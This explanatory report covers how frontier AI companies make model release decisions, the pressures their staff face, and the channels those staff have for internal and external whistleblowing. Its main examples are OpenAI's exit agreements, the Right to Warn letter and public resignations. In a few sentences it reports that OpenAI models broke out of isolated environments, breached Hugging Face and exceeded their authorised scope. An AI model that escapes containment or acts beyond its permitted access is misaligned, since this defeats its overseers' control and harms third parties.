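# Pressure on AI company staff over model releases, and the channels for reporting it

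## Who decides when an AI model is released, and how staff come under pressure

The most capable AI models write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train them. The best known include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Each company regularly faces a release decision: whether to make a model available to outside users, widen or narrow that access, or withdraw the model.

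Releasing an AI model can bring in customers and investment, but it can also give strangers a tool for breaking into computer systems or, in the worst case, making weapons. Chief executives, investors and government officials therefore care about the release date, and some of them have power over the engineers and testers whose findings could affect the decision. An employee who disagrees with them has to work out who will listen and what they might lose by objecting.

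### From training to withdrawal

OpenAI is a useful example because it has published its procedure step by step. The core rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They cover only "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and speeding up AI research. A tester worried about political persuasion, for example, has to raise it elsewhere in the company.

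A halt in training can delay a model's release long before anyone sets a date for it. Under the 2025 rules, a model needed full safeguards during training only if it reached the highest danger level; otherwise they had to be in place by release. OpenAI tightened this after July 2026, when models it was testing broke out of an isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model for doing tasks well), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, a model in training got through a gap in its network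 isolation, and the company halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Before release, every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests. Testers use the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would find ways round the refusals. The tests check whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. "High" means that it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it opens an unprecedented new one. If the automated results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or red teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. Testers have no formal veto, but they can report that a result is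 uncertain or a test unfinished, and a launch that follows the procedure then has to wait.

Outsiders do some of the safety testing before a release. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o before launch, some of them with access for several months. Critics have nonetheless accused the company of rushing its final safety tests of that model. Companies still do much of the testing internally, Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

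The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges its safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, and the last two take time. The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and may decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", and the group commits to keeping its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

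At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they name makes the go/no-go decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), may review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. On paper, the board is the only body inside the company that can stop a release the chief executive wants. It relies heavily on the people it supervises for information, because company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

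An ordinary OpenAI employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework through an internal policy on raising concerns. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports, but neither right lets an employee pause the launch.

A company can release a model in stages, starting with a small group of trusted customers, checking their identities, and widening access as it gains confidence. Test findings can change the terms of release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's model Astra the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards for its release. A company can also decide not to release a model. Later that month, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety.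 CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, though this is the company's own explanation. A model can also be withdrawn after release, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the ordinary shareholders that helps choose the board, provides an outside check. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes, the trust has been able since April 2026 to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers let it examine a risk assessment but not stop a release. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* already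 let staff report breaches anonymously to a designated officer, and in February 2026 the company added further channels and a way to make informal inquiries.

Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that a developer allows to test its models or examine its safety practices, have also gained influence. OpenAI has signed agreements with four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to source code, training data and conversations with researchers. The evaluators' influence depends on what they find and publish. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, takes a similar approach. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers developers the institute's expertise and says the institute does not want to mandate requirements.

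### What makes pressure coercive

Pressure is coercive when it works by threatening a penalty, such as the loss of a job, equity, a contract or a licence, rather than by giving reasons.

A product manager tells a test team that the company wants to launch on 1 May, because a rival plans to launch that week, and asks what the team can finish by then. The team replies that it can't finish one of the tests in time. The manager passes this on, the executives decide to launch anyway, and nobody on the team suffers for speaking up. This is ordinary management. The decision may be a bad one, but the executives knew about the objection when they made it.

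Suppose the manager tells one tester that she will lose her next grant of shares unless she changes "uncertain" to "pass" in her report. This is coercive pressure, and it harms more than the tester, because if she complies, everyone above her will read a result she did not reach.

A government agency is regulating lawfully when it orders another company to suspend a model under a statute that allows such orders. The agency puts its findings in writing, and the company appeals to a court.

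The definition needs to separate this kind of pressure from regulation and ordinary management, which also involve threats. Regulators threaten penalties, often heavy ones, but a legislature granted them the power beforehand, the agency has put its reasons on the record, and a judge can overturn the order. None of this applies when an official phones the chief executive and hints at a cancelled contract. Managers may be able to dismiss the people they instruct, so even a polite deadline carries some threat. A workable test is whether someone is penalized for the objection or finding itself. A tester can expect trouble for refusing to do any work, but should not face it for doing the work and reporting an unwelcome answer.

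Regulation can also take forms other than a suspension order. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) sets out. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims.

Staff can face pressure to release a model sooner, or to hold it back or withdraw it. Complaints about haste are more familiar. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and citing 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI said that month that its new safety requirements slow its releases. Pressure to hold back or withdraw a model gets less attention, but an employee who believes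 a model is safe and useful can also face a threat for saying so.

The pressure also has two main sources. One is company leaders and the investors behind them, and the other is governments. Different governments push in different directions, and so do politicians within the same government. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News noted that President Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails while politicians from both major parties backed limits on AI development. Public argument of this kind becomes coercion only when an official ties a penalty to the outcome, and even then the staff may never hear the threat. For example, if an official threatens the company with the loss of a contract, executives may respond by setting a deadline without telling the testers the reason for it.

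### Why employees find it hard to refuse

Most employees in the United States work at will, meaning that their employer may dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, unless a law or contract forbids the grounds for dismissal. Staff at frontier developers can lose much more than a salary if they lose their jobs, because these companies pay them partly in equity (shares or rights to shares) that they earn over several years. A person who leaves usually forfeits any equity that has not yet vested, meaning that it has not yet been earned. Even vested shares can be hard to sell without the company's cooperation while it remains private.

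Employees also sign confidentiality agreements, promising to keep company information secret. Some sign non-disparagement agreements as well, promising not to criticise the company. An employee who wants to tell an outsider about a worrying test result first has to consider whether doing so would break a contract.

Foreign staff face a further risk if their right to live in the country depends on their job. Workers on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled employees, generally have up to 60 days after their employment ends to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave.

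This pressure affects some staff more than others. An American citizen with savings and vested shares can risk a dispute with the company that a recent hire on a visa cannot, and the recent hire can feel threatened even if no manager makes a threat.

### The vocabulary of reporting

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger at work to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A tester who writes to the board's safety committee is a whistleblower, and so is one who calls a regulator. Retaliation means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming an employee because they made a report or objected. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making.

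Many honest warnings do not qualify for legal protection. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing laws tend to protect people only if they report on a topic the law covers and follow the prescribed route. Most of these laws cover employees. Whether they should also cover contractors is an open question, since wider coverage brings more accountability but requires companies to build more reporting channels. Protection also tends to be weaker in the private sector, which builds most of these models.

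The condition about topics matters most for release decisions. Many whistleblower laws centre on violations of the law, and Bommasani and colleagues, writing before SB 53 passed, pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. A tester who sees someone skip a step may not know whether the law or only company policy required it. OpenAI, for instance, has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in places such as California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond what the law requires.

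### Three views of who should have the last word

People tend to approach these disputes from one of three positions. The first is that the company should decide, because its executives and board are responsible for the product, and that staff who disagree should make their case internally. The second is that insiders may warn outsiders, such as a regulator or a legislator, and that the law should protect them when they do. The third is that the government may intervene, if necessary with a stop order, which legally requires a company to halt the training or release of a model.

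One person can hold more than one of these views. An engineer might want the company to make nearly all release decisions, want legal protection for a colleague who reveals a suppressed test result, and still accept a stop order in an emergency, as long as a court can review it.

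## The case for keeping release decisions and dissent inside the company

One argument for keeping release decisions inside the company is accountability. When a model causes harm, the company that released it faces the lawsuits, the regulators and the angry customers. On this view, whoever answers for the outcome should be the one to weigh the test results against the drawbacks of waiting. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and on any release plans that follow from it, to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

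Staff will disagree about risk even at a well-run company. Two testers can disagree over whether the same result means the model lacks a dangerous skill or that they failed to draw it out. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether leaders made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". If any objection could stop a launch, every employee would have a veto, which OpenAI does not give even to its Safety Advisory Group.

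Leaders also worry that a warning might reveal sensitive information. A test report can describe exactly how testers got around a model's safeguards, which would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Rivals could learn from the training methods. Thieves could use the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to run a copy. In the statement that accompanied its policy, OpenAI (2026) cites national security as a reason for forbidding current and former staff to reveal trade secrets.

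There is some evidence that wider access to company secrets is dangerous. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a weakness during a security review and later used it to get into cloud storage belonging to the bank Capital One. But these incidents involved outside firms with access to sensitive systems or information, so they are weak evidence that telling a regulator about a skipped test is dangerous.

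OpenAI's own rules let staff go to a government agency without telling the company first, and the ban on revealing trade secrets does not override their right to make protected disclosures. Confidentiality is therefore a strong argument against posting a test report online but a much weaker one against calling a regulator privately.

The leaders' last argument is about trust. When OpenAI insiders called for whistleblower protection in June 2024, the company replied that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee. A researcher who fears reading her half-formed doubts in a newspaper will write fewer of them down, and the people deciding on the release will know less. Homewood and colleagues see a similar risk that staff may censor themselves when outsiders review a company. But the researcher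 also has to trust that her manager will not punish her for voicing doubts, and whether she can depends largely on how the company handles objections once staff raise them.

### Where an objection goes at OpenAI

Anyone who works for OpenAI, including interns and contractors, may raise a concern under its policy. Contractors should usually go to their own employer first if the matter does not involve OpenAI employees. In the European Union, the policy also protects former staff and job applicants where the law requires it.

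OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed four channels for reporting concerns: a manager, human resources, the legal team and the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports. The 2026 version adds others, including the Compliance team, which runs the hotline. OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify an anonymous caller.

OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of AI safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. The company checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. OpenAI may also tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.

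OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally. Compliance consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a "formal investigation" and sets no deadline for completing it.

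A tester's report that a colleague skipped a required test could go down either route. The policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it counts an intentional breach of safety policy as misconduct. The tester may not know whether her colleague skipped the test on purpose, so whoever sorts the report has a lot of influence over whether anyone investigates.

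Suppose she reports the skipped test on a Thursday and the launch is on Monday. Even on the faster route, OpenAI might only have confirmed receipt of her report by Monday. The policy doesn't give her or Compliance the power to delay the launch, though the leaders who hear about the problem can still delay it.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and says it may dismiss people who retaliate. It also protects staff who refuse to take part in misconduct. But its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who loses her job after making a report may therefore have to show that her performance was not the real reason. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 drew attention to this problem.

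### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is designated to receive reports of policy breaches, including anonymous ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) notes that the May 2025 version of the policy also commits the company to protecting people who report from retaliation and letting them take reports about the officer to board members. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

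Until recently, outsiders could not read most of these rules. A 2025 appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the French developer Mistral as having no public whistleblowing policy. Anthropic posted its updated policy on reporting breaches in March 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative welcomed the promise of internal and external compliance reviews, but wanted to know how the policy fits with Anthropic's rules on other kinds of wrongdoing.

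The safety frameworks of the other large developers contain less on this subject. Stelling and colleagues found that Microsoft lets staff raise concerns about its framework through existing company channels. xAI promises to protect staff who report breaches, including those who warn government agencies of an imminent threat to public safety. Google DeepMind and Meta scored zero on the study's scale, which means that their frameworks do not mention the subject.

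A company may still have a policy elsewhere. xAI reported an unpublished one in the survey behind *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Meta also has a policy, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes its quality scores as reasonable. In its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute had urged Google DeepMind to publish its policy in full.

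The table compares the six companies, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents for those two and the two outside assessments for the other four. A dash marks a point left open.

| Company | Who may report, and to whom | Anonymous? | Who investigates? | Does the board see it? | Can it delay a release? | Protection from retaliation promised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone working for it, to a manager, Compliance, Legal or the hotline, among others | Yes | Investigators for misconduct; Compliance reviews safety concerns | Only if staff pass it up | No such power in the policy | Yes |
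| Anthropic | Staff, to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | The same officer | There is a route to directors if the report is about the officer | The officer also approves releases | Yes |
| Microsoft | Staff, through existing channels | Yes | — | — | — | Yes |
| xAI | Staff, including to government agencies about imminent threats | — | — | — | No procedure links a crossed danger threshold to a release decision | Yes |
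| Google DeepMind | Not in framework | Not in framework | — | — | Unclear which body could halt a release without executives | Not in framework |
| Meta | Not in framework; separate policy exists | Not in framework | — | — | — | Not in framework |

California law now also requires large frontier developers to run internal reporting channels. OpenAI's policy contains no figures on how many people use its hotline or what came of their reports.

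### How outsiders rate the promises

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was "speak-up culture", which includes anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher scored all the governance criteria, and two others checked the results for consistency.

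Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on speak-up culture, at 90%. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, OpenAI 25% and the chipmaker NVIDIA 10%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero. Speak-up culture counts for less than 1% of a company's total score in the study, so it has little effect on the overall ranking.

OpenAI scored low partly because the researchers read only the safety frameworks. They marked the company down because its framework did not promise protection from retaliation, but OpenAI makes that promise in its separate policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's score is based on a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework. They checked whether companies had made commitments but did not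 test whether those commitments worked.

The Future of Life Institute tries to assess companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies, using public evidence gathered up to 3 June and a survey that includes 16 questions on whistleblowing. Seven outside experts graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades. Three of the four indicators under "Governance and Accountability" concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. The fourth is company structure.

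Anthropic got a B in this category, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek failed. These grades are only a rough guide to whistleblowing, because they also cover company structure and the experts could each weight the indicators as they chose.

The two assessments disagree most sharply about xAI, which scored well for its written promise but failed on governance as a whole. xAI did not answer the institute's latest survey, so the experts had less information. Meta's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on written policies, because the institute found its policy reasonable on paper but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and other suppression of dissent. A Meta employee deciding whether to speak up would probably give more weight to that enforcement than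 to the policy.

It is also unclear whether staff could enforce these promises. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it says so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. The group also cites research by Kohn and others finding that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. That figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because if nearly everyone reports to their employer first, internal reporters will make up most of the cases even if their individual risk is low.

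### When the person receiving the report wants the release

The main weakness of internal channels is that the people who receive a report may also want the model released. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases and handles reports that the company has broken its own rules. An employee who thinks a release broke those rules may therefore be asking the officer to judge their own approval. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. They note that other high-risk industries separate the two roles to help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

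OpenAI sends reports to Compliance, which presumably has less stake in a particular launch. This process works well for a warning that never reached the chief executive, but it offers much less to an employee who thinks the chief executive is wrong. If the chief executive reads a tester's warning, understands it and decides to launch anyway, Compliance could properly close the tester's concern, because the right person made the decision with enough information.

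Companies have three main answers to this objection, one of which is board oversight. OpenAI's board can overrule a release, which earned the company 90% for board oversight in the study by Stelling and colleagues. But the company's policy on raising concerns gives staff no direct way to reach the board's Safety and Security Committee. A concern gets there only if Compliance or someone else forwards it.

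At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk reports, which then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with internal feedback. But if the company justifies going ahead largely because rival models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report as well. This gives them a say in cases where competition is most likely to distort the company's judgement.

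The second answer is anonymity, which works best when many people could have made the report. If only three people ran a test, a detailed account of what went wrong may identify the person who reported it, even if the hotline is secure. Anonymity also doesn't change who judges the report.

Outside evaluators come closest to solving the problem because they do not answer to the executives who want the launch. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. They also suggest ways to limit leaks, such as vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping sensitive documents in a secure room. If a company can let reviewers in on these terms, confidentiality is not a good reason to exclude all outsiders.

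The evaluators still need to be free to publish what they find. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied promised not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic has since gone further with a 2026 policy that bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and lets reviewers publish criticism of its conduct if they protect confidential information. But the company must commission a full review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that can automate AI research to a high degree. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment on a report that executives have already approved.

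An outside review also needs consequences to affect a release. Homewood and colleagues set out several options for when a company is found to have broken its own safety framework. The least demanding option delays nothing. Under a stricter one, the company postpones certain steps, possibly including a release, until it complies in key areas. An employee who told a reviewer about a skipped test could then delay the launch, even if the chief executive had already dismissed her concern.

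## The case for a protected right to warn people outside the company

An employee can tell an outside reviewer about a skipped test only if her company has let a reviewer in. Some current and former staff want the right to warn a regulator, an independent body of experts or, if that fails, the public, without needing the company's permission or losing their jobs or shares for it.

Supporters argue that people who train and test a model can see a danger before anyone outside the company has used it, and that they also hear what their colleagues really think. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers moderate their language in the press but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. His claim is weak evidence because outsiders can't check it, but that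 difficulty is also why he and others want more insiders to be free to speak.

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) made the best-known statement of this view in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they know about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They thought ordinary whistleblower protection didn't help much because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

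They also argued that a company can't be the only judge of complaints about itself. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". This argument applies even when executives are honest, because they may still want to release the model.

The signatories wrote that staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account "so long as there is no effective government oversight". Their case for going to the public therefore weakens as regulators become better informed and more able to act.

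### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to choose between their right to criticise the company and shares they had already earned. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the terms on the news site Vox on 17 May. Five days later, Vox published documents showing how the company had enforced them.

OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, and they tended to assume that vested equity was theirs to keep. But the rules of the holding company that managed the equity required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose it. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. OpenAI's version also barred people from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. In return, they kept only the equity they had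 already earned.

People had little time to get advice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative insisted on the deadline. When a second person asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events when staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would still own the shares but might not be able to sell them for years.

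Another clause let OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. For a tester thinking of opposing a release, this was arguably worse than the exit agreement, because it put her shares at risk while she still worked there. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

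Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed the June letter, left OpenAI in 2024 after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a more advanced form of AI, Quartz reported. Most people who left gave in and signed the exit papers, but he refused, which left him free to criticise the company. By one account, the equity he put at risk was worth nearly $2 million.

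The agreements also made it hard for outsiders to interpret former employees' silence. When several senior people left OpenAI that May, the public could not tell whether other former employees had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them.

### What OpenAI changed, and what Altman said he knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

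The documents that Vox obtained make these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day deadline. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, which contained the clauses on cancelling equity. Chief executives sign many long documents, and his signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered those clauses, so Gizmodo went a little too far in concluding that the papers suggested he did know. But OpenAI representatives were still using the threat in emails that spring, and the company did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge.

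OpenAI's threat to take back equity had already worked on everyone who signed. Altman's statement that the company never took any back may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause was "mutual", meaning that both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) that the company had released a majority of past employees. Kokotajlo therefore should not have lost his shares by refusing to sign, though he could not have known that at the time.

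OpenAI was less clear about tender offers. When Vox asked whether it would still exclude people from them, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change". The spokesperson did not promise this, or mention people who refused to sign or who criticised the company.

### The Right to Warn letter

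The open letter appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, even though the company had just promised not to take away anyone's vested equity. They may have doubted the promise, or worried more about their jobs and unvested shares, which it did not cover.

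The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and never punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those bodies or the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
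4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the most controversial because it covers confidential material. The signatories limited it by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to stay free to go to the public.

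OpenAI replied by pointing to its hotline and board committee, but neither let staff raise concerns outside the company, as they had asked to do. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), cited both the letter and the exit agreements when they wrote to Altman.

Companies have made the most progress on non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI dropped most of its own before the letter appeared, and Anthropic has since promised to limit them, but Meta was still enforcing one in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

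Progress on anonymous reporting is partial. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept anonymous reports, but someone inside the company usually decides what the board hears, which is what the signatories wanted to avoid.

It is harder to say whether companies now support open criticism. Some employees do criticise their employers in public, but a company can tolerate criticism without promising to keep doing so. There is less sign that companies have moved towards protecting staff who disclose confidential information. OpenAI's exemption for protected disclosures falls short of the request, because the signatories wanted protection in cases where the law offers none.

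### Resigning in public

Staff who don't trust any formal route can resign and explain why. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, did this in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Zoë Hitzig was one of two researchers who resigned publicly in February 2026. She left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she argued that people confide in the chatbot and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they reveal. She proposed independent oversight of how the company uses people's data and other ways to fund the service. OpenAI went ahead with its advertising tests.

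Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. He wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not identify a release or ask Anthropic for a specific change, so a regulator who read the letter would have had nothing to investigate.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September got far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first phase of training, which gives a model its general knowledge. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

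He urged researchers at the AI companies to "call for different conditions". He also suggested that rival companies might need to agree to slow down, or that the industry might need a temporary ban on some model improvements.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply is arguably better evidence than the resignation, because he still worked at Anthropic and had more to lose by agreeing. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

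Resigning is an expensive way to warn people. Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two short of the six that new staff must complete before any stock vests, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He lost that money without anyone needing to threaten him, and the same schedule gives any new employee with doubts a reason to keep quiet for a while. Someone who resigns also loses access to later test results, so they can usually give only one well-informed warning.

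### Signing a letter together

Signing a joint letter lets staff speak publicly and keep their jobs. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day.

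They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. They worried that AI systems might soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems, and that progress could then move too fast for people to control the results. They argued that companies might need to slow down together because competition discourages any of them from slowing down alone.

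A copy of the launch-day list posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among them were Coxon, who resigned six weeks later, and William Saunders, Daniel Ziegler and Neel Nanda, who had signed the 2024 letter. Saunders and Ziegler had left OpenAI and were now working at Anthropic, so signing the earlier letter had not shut them out of the industry.

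The companies responded very differently from how OpenAI had in 2024. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

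This support makes the letter a poor test of whether staff can safely criticise their employers. The signatories blamed competition in general and did not accuse any company of wrongdoing. Even so, 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously.

Some signatories went further in their comments. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen the pace of AI put "pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", although he didn't think progress was dangerously fast yet. Both are named employees making first-hand claims, but neither identifies a test or release that an outsider could check.

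Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, thought the statement greatly understated the danger. Other critics saw it as a step towards international tyranny, or as an attempt by AI companies to protect their profits. The request was deliberately modest so that people with very different views could sign, which helps explain both the number of signatures and the lack of detail.

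### Objections to a right to warn

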